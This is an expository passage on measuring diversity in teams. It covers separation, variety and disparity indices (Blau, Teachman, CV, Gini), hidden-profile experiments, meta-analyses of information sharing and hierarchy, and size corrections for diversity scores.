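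If a team needs only one member who knows the right fact, the first member from a second field should add the most. Suppose that people in the same field know the same things, and that the members from each field have an independent 30 per cent chance of knowing the fact. A team from one field then has the fact 30 per cent of the time, and a team from two fields has it 51 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Going from seven fields to eight raises the chance only from 92 to 94 per cent, because another member probably knows the fact already.

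Both indices have diminishing returns, though to different degrees. The table starts with eight psychologists and replaces them one at a time with someone from a field not yet represented.

| Members from other fields | Blau's index | Gain | Teachman's index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 1 | .219 | .219 | 0.377 | .377 |
| 2 | .406 | .188 | 0.736 | .359 |
| 3 | .563 | .156 | 1.074 | .338 |
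| 4 | .688 | .125 | 1.386 | .313 |
| 5 | .781 | .094 | 1.667 | .281 |
| 6 | .844 | .063 | 1.906 | .239 |
| 7 | .875 | .031 | 2.079 | .173 |

In an eight-person team that starts with one shared specialty, members are replaced one at a time by outsiders who each bring a different specialty. The first outsider raises Blau's index seven times as much as the seventh does, but raises Teachman's index only about twice as much. A researcher who correlates performance with Blau's index is therefore assuming that the first outsider matters far more than the seventh, whether or not the study's theory supports that assumption.

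If new ideas come from recombination, meaning the joining of two fields, then the number of pairs of fields matters. A second field adds one pair and an eighth adds seven, so each new field would add more pairs than the last. The benefit is limited because people have to understand one another. Østergaard and Timmermans cite the argument that people learn more from each other when their knowledge is fairly close, and the related idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply new knowledge. Some of the 28 pairs in Team V may have nothing useful to say to each other, and it is hard to guess in advance how many do.

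### Facts that only one member knows

Variety can help only if members tell one another what they know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether they do. It began a long series of studies of "hidden profiles", tasks in which a group can find the best choice only by pooling its members' information. The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which groups of three chose among job candidates, belongs to the same series.

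At Miami University, 228 students met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. The experimenters wrote 16 items about each candidate and classified them as positive, neutral or negative using ratings from other participants. Candidate A had eight positive and four negative items, while candidates B and C each had four positive and four negative. The remaining items were neutral. A was therefore the best choice, but only in the sense that the full set of items favoured him.

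In some groups, every member read all the items. In others, each member read only some of them, but the group together had them all. One version of this second arrangement steered every member towards B. Each member saw two of A's eight positive items and all four of his negative ones, but all four of B's positive items and only one of his four negative ones. Subtracting negatives from positives, A scored +4 and B scored 0 on the full set of items, but A scored −2 and B scored +3 on the items each member saw. In another version, the descriptions given to two members favoured B and those given to the other two favoured C. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

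The students privately noted their preferences, handed back the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the candidates.

| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, all favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

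Of the 38 groups with partial descriptions that reached a decision, only seven (18 per cent) chose A. Picking a candidate at random would have done better. All seven groups included at least two members who already preferred A. Discussion also strengthened the initial error. Where the descriptions favoured B, his support grew from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards.

Stasser and Titus explained this with a model in which discussion is a biased sample of what members know. Part of the bias arises because a fact known to more members has more chances of being mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = .76, and a fact that only one knows with probability .30. The rest arises because people more readily recall points in favour of the candidate they prefer and feel that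 they ought to argue for him. What members remembered afterwards fits this account. In the groups with partial descriptions, members recalled more of the winner's good points than they had before the discussion, though most had already read them. Their recall of his bad points, most of which only one member had read, did not rise significantly.

Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to search more thoroughly and discover A. But the split groups chose A slightly less often than the groups united behind B, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't fit well with the 2006 experiment, in which disagreement helped even when nobody initially preferred the best candidate. The 2006 result deserves more weight because that experiment was much larger, and the earlier comparison, of 17 and 21 groups, was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from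 disagreement.

In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) examined whether the students might have chosen poorly because they did not care who won or wanted different things in a president. They gave all members the same preferences over the candidates' characteristics and offered money as an incentive. Groups still chose an inferior alternative most of the time.

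In these experiments, strangers receive facts at random, so nobody has reason to expect special knowledge from a particular member. In Team V, by contrast, everyone knows which member is the linguist and can ask her about language. That should make unshared knowledge easier to find, although a junior specialist may still stay silent in front of a senior colleague. The students also worked from memory, whereas a real team can look things up. The 18 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often professional teams go wrong, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any meeting where people speak from memory and time is short.

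### What makes members share

Evidence from outside the laboratory is broader but less precise. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, pooled 72 studies with 4,795 groups. They distinguished the "uniqueness" of sharing (how much a group discusses facts that only some members hold) from its "openness" (how freely members talk about the work in general). Groups that shared more information tended to perform better in every kind of task and setting the study compared. In a summary for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2009) reports that groups still spent most of their time discussing what all members already knew.

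Groups shared more information when they cooperated, when someone had structured the discussion, and when the task had a demonstrably correct answer. An experimenter can change whether groups believe there is such an answer without changing the task. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, and others believed they did not and would have to make a judgement. The reasoning was that people keep looking for the missing clue if they expect a solution, but look for agreement if they expect to make a judgement.

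In the pooled studies, teams with more heterogeneous members shared less information. This is the main difficulty with variety, since these teams have the most to share. But the measurement is weak. Researchers typically scored similarity of function or knowledge by asking members how alike they were or by computing a standard deviation, which measures separation and is meaningless for categories such as job functions. The finding may therefore reflect how different members felt more than differences in what they knew.

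The studies also lean heavily towards hidden-profile decisions. Of the performance measures, 46 concerned the quality of a decision and only eight were objective results such as profits or simulation scores. How members communicate also matters. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that working through technology improved the sharing of unique information but made communication less open. A team of specialists who rarely meet might therefore share more of the facts that only one of them knows, but talk less about everything else.

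### Variety and size in research groups

Scientific collaborations are a good place to look for the benefits of variety because funders often assemble them to get those benefits. In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, Cummings and colleagues (2013) followed 549 research groups. They counted publications and citations before each project started and again five to nine years later, and compared groups by size and by how many disciplines and institutions the members came from.

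Larger groups produced more than smaller ones, but each additional member added less when the group was more heterogeneous. A regression can capture this by including the product of size and heterogeneity, as with the SD and a team's average. One more member then adds b + e × heterogeneity, where b is the gain in a single-discipline group and e, the coefficient on the product, is negative. In an invented example where b is 1 publication, e is −0.8 and heterogeneity is measured with Blau's index, an extra member adds 1 publication in a single-discipline group, 0.6 in a group with an index of .5, and 0.3 in a group like Team V. Even there, the larger group publishes more in total. The result is therefore evidence that mixed groups gain less from growing, not that mixing disciplines lowers output.

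The pattern was the same for disciplines and for institutions. Two chemists at different universities do not necessarily know different things, so a lack of common knowledge cannot fully explain it. Cummings and colleagues point to weak identification with the group, which matters more in large groups because motivating members and coordinating their work takes more effort. They suggest that smaller, more cohesive units make better use of diversity. The study can't establish cause, because it did not assign scientists to groups at random, and large mixed groups may take on projects that are harder to publish from. Citations are also an uncertain measure of work that falls between fields, since each field may regard it as belonging to the other.

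*Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) concerns gender in research teams. Gender counts as variety only if men and women bring different experience to the work. Among papers on natural language processing and on library science, citations over two years rose with gender diversity and then fell. Citations were highest when 5 to 15 per cent of a paper's authors belonged to the less common gender, or about .10 to .26 on Blau's index, which has a maximum of .5 for two categories.

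Unless the comparison holds the number of authors constant, part of the apparent benefit of a small minority may come from team size. One person makes up 15 per cent or less of a team only if the team has at least seven authors, so no mixed team of six or fewer can fall in the best range. The finding may therefore not support the idea that the first member who differs from the rest adds the most.

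## Disparity, or members who hold unequal shares

Disparity concerns things that people want more of, such as pay, power and prestige. The usual indices are the coefficient of variation (CV) and the Gini coefficient. Both divide the differences between members by the team's average, because a gap of $10,000 matters more among people who earn $20,000 than among people who earn $1 million.

### Two measures of inequality

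The CV is the standard deviation divided by the average, m:

CV = SD ÷ m

Suppose that one of a team's eight scientists has 10 publications and the other seven have none. The average is 1.25 and the SD is 3.31, so the CV is 2.65. No team of eight can score higher, as an equivalent formula makes clear. If sᵢ is member i's share of the team's total, then

CV = √( n × Σᵢ sᵢ² − 1 )

The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so the sum of their squares is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when one member has everything. The maximum CV is therefore √(n − 1), which is √7, or about 2.65, for eight people.

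The Gini coefficient compares members with one another, as the mean Euclidean distance does, but without squaring the differences:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2 × n² × m)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. In the same team, the published scientist is 10 publications away from each of seven colleagues, and every pair counts twice, so the differences add up to 140. Dividing by 2 × 64 × 1.25 = 160 gives .875. This is again the highest possible value, which is 1 − 1/n for a team of n people. (The index has nothing but a name in common with the Gini-Simpson index, the other name for Blau's.)

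Economists explain the Gini coefficient with a graph called the Lorenz curve. They line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more income the richest people have, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. For the eight scientists, the curve stays at zero for the first seven people and then rises to 100 per cent at the eighth.

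If instead seven scientists have 10 publications each and one has none, the SD stays the same, but the CV and the Gini coefficient fall steeply.

| Publications | Average | SD | CV | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member has 10, seven have 0 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 2.65 | .875 |
| Four members have 10, four have 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | .500 |
| Seven members have 10, one has 0 | 8.75 | 3.31 | 0.38 | .125 |

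Disparity is asymmetrical. In a team of eight, inequality is extreme if one member has everything and mild if one member has nothing and the other seven have equal shares, even though the distances between members are the same in both cases. The standard deviation is the same for these two teams and higher for the evenly split team.

The indices also differ in how they change when everyone's score changes in the same way. Adding a positive constant to every score leaves the SD the same but lowers the CV and the Gini coefficient. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the SD but not the CV or the Gini coefficient. If five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 and their pay doubles, the SD doubles from 1,414 to 2,828, but the CV stays at .47 and the Gini coefficient at .27. The CV and the Gini coefficient are therefore the same whether a researcher records pay in dollars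 or cents.

The maximum values of the CV and the Gini coefficient rise with team size. When one member of a team of three has everything, the CV is 1.41 and the Gini coefficient is .67. In a team of ten, they are 3 and .90. Few real teams come near these values. *Disparity in organizational research* (Wei, Allen and Liu, 2015) uses the annual reports of 3,929 listed companies, in which the highest-paid executive earned on average 8.6 times as much as the lowest-paid one. If one member of a five-person team earns 8.6 times as much as each of the others, the team's Gini coefficient is .48, compared with a maximum of .80 for five people. Most research on pay therefore concerns the lower and middle part of the range.

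### Why zero has to mean none

Any index that divides by the average, including the CV and the Gini coefficient, needs a scale with a true zero. If one team member rates their influence at 7 on a 1 to 7 scale and seven rate theirs at 1, the average is 1.75 and the CV is 1.13, which is moderate inequality for a team of eight. If the researcher numbers the same answer options from 0 to 6, the average falls to 0.75 and the CV rises to 2.65, the maximum for a team of that size.

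The way a scale is numbered can even change which of two teams appears more unequal. Wei and colleagues compare a four-person team that scores 10, 10, 16 and 16 with one that scores 10, 10, 11 and 16. The CV is .23 for the first team and .21 for the second. Subtracting 10 from every score, which is allowed if the zero point is arbitrary, raises the CVs to 1.00 and 1.42 and reverses the order. The order of the Gini coefficients also reverses, from .12 and .10 to .50 and .68.

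Pay, publications and budgets have true zeros, but much research on power and status relies on questionnaire ratings, which do not. In a 2010 study of power in work groups, for example, Greer and van Kleef used a five-point rating scale and computed the SD. The SD does not require a true zero, but in a team of eight it is greatest when four members are powerful and four are powerless. On a scale from 0 to 4, that team has an SD of 2, whereas a team with one all-powerful member and seven powerless ones has an SD of 1.32. Neither the SD nor an index that requires a true zero suits such ratings, and Wei and colleagues conclude that researchers still need a measure for them. One practical alternative is to count something that has a true zero, such as how many people report to each member or how much money each can spend without asking.

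The CV can be computed for a variable with a true zero, but it isn't always the right measure. Researchers who use it for age, which has a true zero, are usually interested in how far apart members are, which is separation.

### When the average does the work

Even with a suitable attribute, the CV makes a strong assumption about how spread affects a team. In Sørensen, in *The Use and Misuse of the Coefficient of Variation*, the target is research on length of service, or tenure, where 16 of 21 studies in one review had used the CV. If a researcher predicts an outcome y from the CV alone,

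y = a + b × (S ÷ M)

where S is the SD and M the average, then one more unit of spread changes the outcome by b ÷ M. An SD of two years must therefore matter four times as much in a team with an average tenure of five years as in a team with an average of twenty. That may be true, but the formula assumes it without any test.

The formula can also make an effect of the average look like an effect of spread. Suppose that managers leave less often when their team has been together for a long time, and that the spread of tenure makes no difference. Teams with a low average tenure then lose more people. They also tend to have a high CV, because the average is in the denominator, so the CV will predict departures even though spread has no effect. For the same reason, the CV falls as a team stays together. A team whose members have served 1, 3 and 5 years has a CV of .54, and five years later the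 same three people have a CV of .20, although they are as far apart as before.

Sørensen's remedy is to estimate the effects of the average, the spread and their ratio together:

y = a + b₁ × (1 ÷ M) + b₂ × S + b₃ × (S ÷ M)

Each additional unit of spread changes the outcome by b₂ + b₃ ÷ M. If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, the CV is the right measure. If b₃ is zero, spread has the same effect at every level of the average. If only b₁ differs from zero, spread has no effect.

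Sørensen tried a version of this on some 7,600 managers of American television stations in 24 broadcast markets between 1953 and 1988. The usual analysis, with the CV of tenure alone, gave a result like many earlier ones. Each extra point of CV went with a departure rate about 10 per cent higher, and the link was statistically significant. When Sørensen entered the average and the SD separately, each extra year of average tenure went with a rate about 5.5 per cent lower and the SD had no significant effect, so the apparent effect of the CV had come from the average.

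A final analysis added the product of the average and the SD. The effect of spread grew as average tenure rose, whereas using the CV assumes that it shrinks. The estimated coefficients imply that one more year of SD had almost no effect on the departure rate where managers had served two years on average, but raised it by about 5 per cent where they had served ten. Sørensen suggests that a large spread in a long-serving team may come from a few newcomers among veterans, and warns that the pattern could be specific to television stations.

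The criticism is weaker for pay than for tenure. Theories about tenure mostly concern how far apart members are, and dividing by the average distorts that distance, while theories about inequality concern relative shares. But the effect of a given pay gap might not shrink in exact proportion as average pay rises, and well-paid teams may differ from badly paid ones in other ways, so researchers who study pay also need the full regression.

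The three terms overlap heavily, which can make their separate effects hard to estimate. Wei and colleagues recommend subtracting the sample average from S and from 1 ÷ M before multiplying them. Algebraically, this changes neither b₃ nor the precision of its estimate, but b₂ becomes the effect of spread in a team with an average value of 1 ÷ M, which readers can interpret directly.

### How much the choice of index matters

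Economists use two other indices of inequality that occasionally appear in research on organisations. The Theil index is ln n minus the entropy of members' shares of the resource, so it reverses Teachman's index and applies it to money or power. It is 0 when the shares are equal and ln n when one member has everything. The relative mean deviation is the proportion of the team's total that would have to be transferred to make everyone's share equal. For the five people who earn from $1,000 to $5,000, it is .20, because moving $3,000 of the $15,000 would equalise their pay.

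A good index should fall whenever a richer member gives something to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. If four people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and the richest gives $800 to the poorest, the Gini coefficient drops from .25 to .13 and the CV from .45 to .24. The relative mean deviation fails this test for some transfers. It does not change when the $4,000 earner gives $400 to the $3,000 earner, because both stay above the average of $2,500.

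To test whether such differences matter in practice, Wei and colleagues simulated teams of 5 to 15 people whose pay was drawn at random from either a normal distribution or a skewed one, in which a few people earn far more than the rest. The highest pay was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the lowest, and samples ranged from 30 to 1,000 teams. For each combination, they generated 1,000 samples and correlated the five indices with one another.

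The coefficient of variation (CV), the Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the relative mean deviation agreed closely. Their average correlations were above .94, except those between the CV and the relative mean deviation in skewed samples, which were .89 to .94. The standard deviation (SD) agreed less with the other four. Its average correlations with them ranged from .44 to .86, and all were below .61 when pay was skewed and the gap was 1,000 to 1. In individual small samples with skewed pay, the SD could correlate negatively with the other indices.

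In a second simulation, Wei and colleagues generated an outcome that correlated with the Gini coefficient at .10, .30 or .50, then correlated it with the other indices. The results for the CV, the Theil index and the relative mean deviation were nearly the same as for the Gini coefficient, but those for the SD were lower. With 100 teams, a 100 to 1 pay gap and a true correlation of .30, the correlation with the SD averaged .22 for normally distributed pay and .18 for skewed pay. By the usual formula for sample size, a study needs about 85 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .30, and about 240 for one of .18.

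The SD was bound to do worse because the simulated outcome depended on the Gini coefficient. The simulation shows how large the error is if inequality is what matters, but it cannot show that this is true of real teams. In the 42 real studies that Wei and colleagues reviewed, correlations between the CV and the Gini coefficient ranged from .71 to .99. Three studies reached different conclusions with the two indices, though one of them had only 44 groups. Others found that replacing either index with the SD changed nothing. Reporting more than one index takes little extra work, and a result that holds with only one of them deserves suspicion.

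### Why unequal shares should cause trouble

Theories of inequality predict three main kinds of harm, the first of which is competition. When a team's rewards go mostly to one or two people, a member gains more by getting ahead of colleagues than by helping them. Members who compete have reason to withhold information, take credit for shared work and challenge one another's standing. A large prize may also make people work harder, but not always on the team's task.

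The second effect of disparity is silence. Members with little power risk more by disagreeing with a powerful colleague, and others pay them less attention when they speak. The powerful member talks more and gets more recognition, which confirms the ranking. If Team D's seven novices keep their doubts from the renowned professor, the team gains little from what they know.

Members who think their share is unfair may also put in less effort or leave. All these accounts depend on members knowing how unequal their shares are. Where pay is secret, a Gini coefficient calculated from the payroll may bear little relation to the inequality that members perceive, and Wei and colleagues suggest that perceived inequality could determine how much objective inequality matters.

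*Hierarchical differentiation* gathers some evidence for each prediction. It cites Wade, O'Reilly and Pollock, who found more departures where pay gaps were wide, and Bloom, who found that Major League Baseball teams with wide gaps did worse on the field. It also cites an experimental study by Woolley and colleagues, in which groups whose members contributed more equally to discussion had higher collective intelligence, meaning they did better across a range of tasks.

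The baseball result is less solid than its fame suggests. Bloom's is one of the three studies whose conclusions differed between the CV and the Gini coefficient. Bloom also used the logarithm of pay, whereas Wei and colleagues advise using raw figures because a transformation changes the distribution. Halevy and colleagues, who studied pay in basketball teams, are among those who found that hierarchy helped performance. Frick, Prinz and Winkelmann studied baseball, basketball, football and hockey and found evidence in both directions.

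### The case for a clear hierarchy

Defenders of hierarchy argue that it helps teams settle disagreements. Eight equals who disagree about how to treat a patient have no agreed way to stop arguing, whereas a team with a recognised leader can reach a decision and act. Members who know whom to defer to also spend less time fighting over rank. Sanner and Bunderson (2017), in *The Truth About Hierarchy*, argue that teams which insist on being flat often become unfocused and inefficient, because equality keeps the more expert members from resolving conflicts. They believe that the right hierarchy helps teams learn and innovate. Their article, published in a management magazine, argues for one side, but it identifies the issue at the centre of much of the dispute, which is who is at the top and why.

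Another possibility is that critics and defenders of hierarchy mean different things by it. *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter* (Bunderson, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier research and found that 88 per cent of studies of hierarchy in task groups had treated it as inequality. Some measured centralization, the concentration of power or status in one or a few members, with indices such as the Gini coefficient. Others measured steepness, the overall size of the differences between members, with the standard deviation or the mean Euclidean distance. In Harrison and Klein's terms, the studies of steepness used indices of separation to measure disparity.

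Bunderson and colleagues propose a third view, which comes from research on animals and social networks. Biologists study dominance in a flock of chickens by recording which bird gives way to which, and a researcher can similarly ask who influences whom in each pair of colleagues. The team is a hierarchy if influence never flows back to where it came from, a property called acyclicity. For example, if Ann influences Bob and Bob influences Carol, then Carol has no influence over Ann, either directly or through anyone else.

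Hospital trauma teams are an example. The senior physician can overrule the fellow and the resident, and the fellow can overrule the resident, but not the reverse. Everyone knows who has the last word, and an earlier study of such teams found that this clarity made it easier to shift leadership between people during an emergency.

A team can have a perfect chain of influence and almost no inequality. The table shows four arrangements of six people, with the Gini coefficient of the number of colleagues each person directly influences. The highest possible coefficient for six people is .83.

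| Arrangement | Colleagues each member influences | Gini | Loops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member influences the next, and the last influences nobody | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | .17 | No |
| Each member influences everyone below | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | .39 | No |
| One boss influences the other five | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | .83 | No |
| Each member influences the next, and the last influences the first | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

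The first three arrangements are all complete hierarchies in the network sense, but their Gini coefficients range from .17 to .83. The last arrangement adds one link to the first, which turns a clear chain of command into a circle in which nobody has the final say, yet the Gini coefficient barely changes.

To measure loops, a researcher has to ask members about each pair. Comparing members' ranks or salaries cannot reveal a loop, because if Ann earns more than Bob and Bob more than Carol, Ann must earn more than Carol. Salaries are also a poor guide to who defers to whom. Bunderson and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attribute has to correlate above .90 with influence in pairs to produce even a moderately clear ranking, and correlations that high are rare in animals or people.

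Bunderson and colleagues studied 75 teams from a range of industries and found that teams with fewer loops had less conflict, which in turn was linked to better performance and more satisfied members. More centralized or steeper teams had more conflict, performed worse and had less satisfied members, particularly when the work was complex. The result offers a way to reconcile the two views of hierarchy, since teams can benefit from a clear order of deference even though unequal shares harm them.

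It still rests on one sample of 75 teams. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about .23 to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to overestimate small effects. Previous research on complex tasks also had mixed results, with some studies finding that hierarchy helped more when the work was complex.

### What the pooled evidence shows

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018), the largest test of the two positions, combined 54 studies with 13,914 teams. On average, more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a corrected correlation of −.08) and had lower viability (−.11), meaning their members were less able or willing to keep working together. By Rosenthal and Rubin's method, a correlation of −.08 corresponds to a success rate of 46 per cent for more hierarchical teams and 54 per cent for less hierarchical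 ones.

Greer and colleagues also tested why hierarchy hurts performance. It did so through states that make conflict more likely, as critics of hierarchy would expect. They did not find that hierarchy improved performance by improving coordination, as its defenders predict. Conflict could plausibly produce an effect of this size. Yuan and colleagues' meta-analysis of conflict put the correlation between status conflict and performance at −.38, so a correlation of about .21 between hierarchy and status conflict would be enough to produce the −.08 between hierarchy and performance. The evidence is mostly correlational, though, and a struggling team might also become more hierarchical because somebody takes charge.

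Task complexity and members' dependence on one another did not reliably change the effect of hierarchy, so they don't explain the mixed results. The finding on dependence counts against the natural explanation for the sports results, that basketball players rely on their teammates more than baseball players do. Hierarchy helped more when the task was ambiguous, which fits the idea that someone has to decide what the team is trying to do.

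Hierarchy was more harmful in teams with greater skill differentiation, meaning that members have different specialised skills, and in teams whose ranking could easily change. An early version of the article reported the same for teams with unstable membership, but this result no longer held after a correction. One study had been coded as the wrong form of hierarchy, and recoding it weakened the finding.

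The correction also left only one study of hierarchy without loops in the dataset, the study of 75 teams by Bunderson and colleagues. The pooled data showed no difference between chains of influence, steepness and centralization, but a comparison that has only one study on one side is unlikely to detect a difference. The −.08 is therefore an average for hierarchy as inequality. It also combines studies that used indices of disparity with studies that used the SD, and according to the simulations of pay, the SD could have made some of those correlations too small.

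### Rank that follows competence

If expertise entitles someone to lead, the effect of unequal power should depend on whether the powerful member is the competent one. Tarakci, Greer and Groenen (2016) tested this in *When does power disparity help or hurt group performance?* using computer simulations of interacting group members, then a study of fraud-investigation groups at work, and then a laboratory experiment with several rounds. In the simulations, unequal power improved performance when power shifted towards whoever was competent at the current task, and reduced it when power stayed fixed or went to someone less competent. The results from the fraud investigators and the laboratory were consistent with this.

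A simple calculation shows why matching power to competence matters. Suppose a team of eight answers yes-or-no questions, and on each question one member is an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, while the other seven are each right 60 per cent of the time. If members judge independently and vote, with a coin toss to break ties, the team is right about 76 per cent of the time. Letting the expert decide alone raises this by about 4 percentage points, and letting one of the others decide alone lowers it by about 16.

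Now suppose that the expert changes from question to question, with each member taking the role equally often. A permanent leader is then the expert on one question in eight and is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. A team that always lets the current expert decide is still right 80 per cent of the time. These invented figures make voting look more accurate than it would be in practice, because real colleagues often make the same mistakes. Even so, the example may help explain why a fixed hierarchy could be especially harmful among specialists, as Greer and colleagues found, and why unequal power can cancel the benefit of variety.

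Greer and colleagues' meta-analysis found more harm when rankings could easily change, which seems to contradict Tarakci and colleagues' finding that power should move. Both can be right if the effect depends on how power moves. Members have reason to fight for position when anybody can challenge the ranking at any time. But when a patient stops breathing, a surgeon can hand over to the anaesthetist and take charge again afterwards without losing rank, and both know why the change happened. It is less clear whether teams can arrange this deliberately, because members have to recognise expertise correctly and they notice confidence more easily than competence.

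Most studies of hierarchy combine power, which is control over resources, with status, which is the respect of others. More recent work separates them. In *A Tale of Two Hierarchies*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2022) found that differences in power do more damage when members also differ widely in status, because differences in status make the team's climate more competitive. The damage is greater still when the people with power are not the ones their colleagues respect. This fits the findings on competence, since respect in a working team partly reflects what people are good at. A researcher who adds power and status into a single score of "hierarchy", or measures only one of them, would miss this interaction.

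## Team size, and teams within a field

Studies of real teams usually mix team sizes, and size affects all six indices even when every team recruits in the same way.

### Why small teams score low

Suppose that a large field has equal numbers of psychologists, physicians, linguists and economists, which gives it a Blau's index of .75, and that someone forms teams by drawing people from it at random. The two random picks behind Blau's index land on the same person one time in n in a team of n members, and then the disciplines must match. Otherwise the picks are two different people, whose disciplines differ 75 per cent of the time. The average score of such teams is therefore

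(1 − 1/n) × .75

or .50 for teams of three and .675 for teams of ten.

In *Size does matter*, Biemann and Kearney (2010) used simulated data to show that all six common indices are biased in this way when a sample contains teams of different sizes, and they gave corrected formulas for all six. The table shows the bias for four of the indices, with and without a standard correction. The SD results are for a field where opinions follow a bell curve with an SD of 1. The Gini coefficient results are for a field where pay follows an exponential distribution, in which many people earn little and a few earn a lot.

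| Index | Whole field | Average, teams of 3 | Average, teams of 10 | Corrected, teams of 3 | Corrected, teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blau's index | .75 | .50 | .675 | .75 | .75 |
| Teachman's index | 1.39 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Gini coefficient | .50 | .33 | .45 | .50 | .50 |

Most corrections replace n with n − 1 somewhere in the formula. If nₖ is the number of members in category k, then

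corrected Blau's index = 1 − Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

The chance that two different members differ in discipline equals the ordinary index multiplied by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the team size. Simpson gave the same correction in *Measurement of Diversity* (1949), where he also criticized an older index because its values were not always independent of sample size. The same factor corrects the Gini coefficient.

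Dividing the sum of squares by n − 1 before taking the root removes the bias from the variance but leaves a little in the SD. The same change raises the highest possible CV from √(n − 1) to √n, so a team of ten in which one member has everything still scores far above a team of three in which one member has everything. For the mean Euclidean distance, Biemann and Kearney average the plain differences between members, so their values do not match those from Harrison and Klein's formula.

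No correction removes the bias from Teachman's index completely. The table uses a common approximate correction, which adds (K − 1) ÷ 2n to the index, where K is the number of disciplines in the field. In *Shannon diversity index*, Konopiński (2020) urged population geneticists to stop using the plain formula because of the same bias.

This bias can make diversity and performance correlate even when diversity has no effect. Suppose that half the teams in a study have three members and half have ten, all drawn at random from the field of four disciplines. Team size then correlates with Blau's index at about .57. Suppose also that team size correlates with publications at .50, and that the mix of disciplines has no effect on output. Blau's index will still correlate with publications at .57 × .50, or about .29, which is far above the average correlations that meta-analyses of diversity report.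 With the corrected index, the expected correlation is zero. If larger teams were instead less satisfied, variety would appear to reduce satisfaction.

Team size and diversity can also be correlated in ways that no formula corrects. *Group Size and Its Impact on Diversity-Related Perceptions and Hiring Decisions*, which combines experiments with data on the boards of large American companies, suggests that decision-makers neglect homogeneity in small groups and make more effort to diversify large homogeneous ones. Large boards may therefore be more diverse than small ones even on a corrected index, so researchers also need to include team size in their regressions.

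### A sample or the whole group

Whether to divide by n or n − 1 depends partly on whether the researcher sees the team as a sample or as the whole population. Dividing by n − 1 corrects for sampling, which makes sense if the members stand in for a larger population. If the eight members are the whole team and all eight have answered, the formula with n describes them exactly. Solanas, Selvam and colleagues take this second view in *Some Common Indexes of Group Diversity*, as Harrison and Klein do for the SD, and point out that Biemann and Kearney's criticism concerns using the indices for inference.

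This answer is correct but incomplete, because the false correlation of .29 arises even though every team's score describes that team accurately. The theory being tested is a better guide. If every member has a different discipline, the ordinary Blau's index is .83 for a team of six and .875 for a team of eight, while the corrected index is 1 for both. If variety helps because a team can draw on more kinds of knowledge, the team of eight should score higher, so the ordinary index suits the theory. If differences matter because they affect whether two colleagues like each other, the teams should score the same, since any two colleagues differ in both. For the same reason, n − 1 suits most theories of separation. If all teams in a study are the same size, the choice doesn't affect any correlation, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

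Sometimes the data cover only a sample of the team because some members did not return the questionnaire. Suppose a team has four psychologists and four physicians, so its Blau's index is .50, and a random four of the eight reply. The index for the four who reply averages only .43. Their corrected index averages .57, the same as the full team's corrected index, so multiplying it by 7/8 gives .50 on average.

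Non-response is rarely random. The one member who disagrees with everybody may be the least likely to reply, and no formula can recover that missing opinion. *Examining workgroup diversity effects* (Stanley, Allen and colleagues, 2011) explains that missing replies may weaken the correlation between diversity and outcomes, so some researchers keep only teams whose response rate reaches a set level. This makes the scores more accurate but leaves fewer teams. *Excluding Small Groups from Group Research Designs* (Biemann and Heidemeier, 2012) describes a controversy over whether dropping small or incomplete groups improves a study's statistical power.

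### The highest score a team can reach

Small teams also have lower ceilings. The usual maximum of Blau's index for eight categories, .875, requires the same number of members in each category, which a team of five cannot manage. Its best arrangement is five members in five different categories, which gives 1 − 5/25 = .80. Solanas and colleagues worked out such attainable maxima for the common indices. For Blau's index, if n people fill K categories as evenly as they can, with m in each and a left over, then

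maximum = 1 − [ (K − a) × m² + a × (m + 1)² ] ÷ n²

With six categories, the usual maximum is .833, but the attainable one is .816 for seven people, .828 for thirteen and .831 for nineteen.

The maximum SD for a team with an odd number of members, n, is the maximum for an even-sized team multiplied by √(1 − 1/n²). For seven people on a 1 to 7 scale, this gives 2.97. On a personality scale from 0 to 48, the maximum is 22.63 for three people, compared with 24 for an even-sized team.

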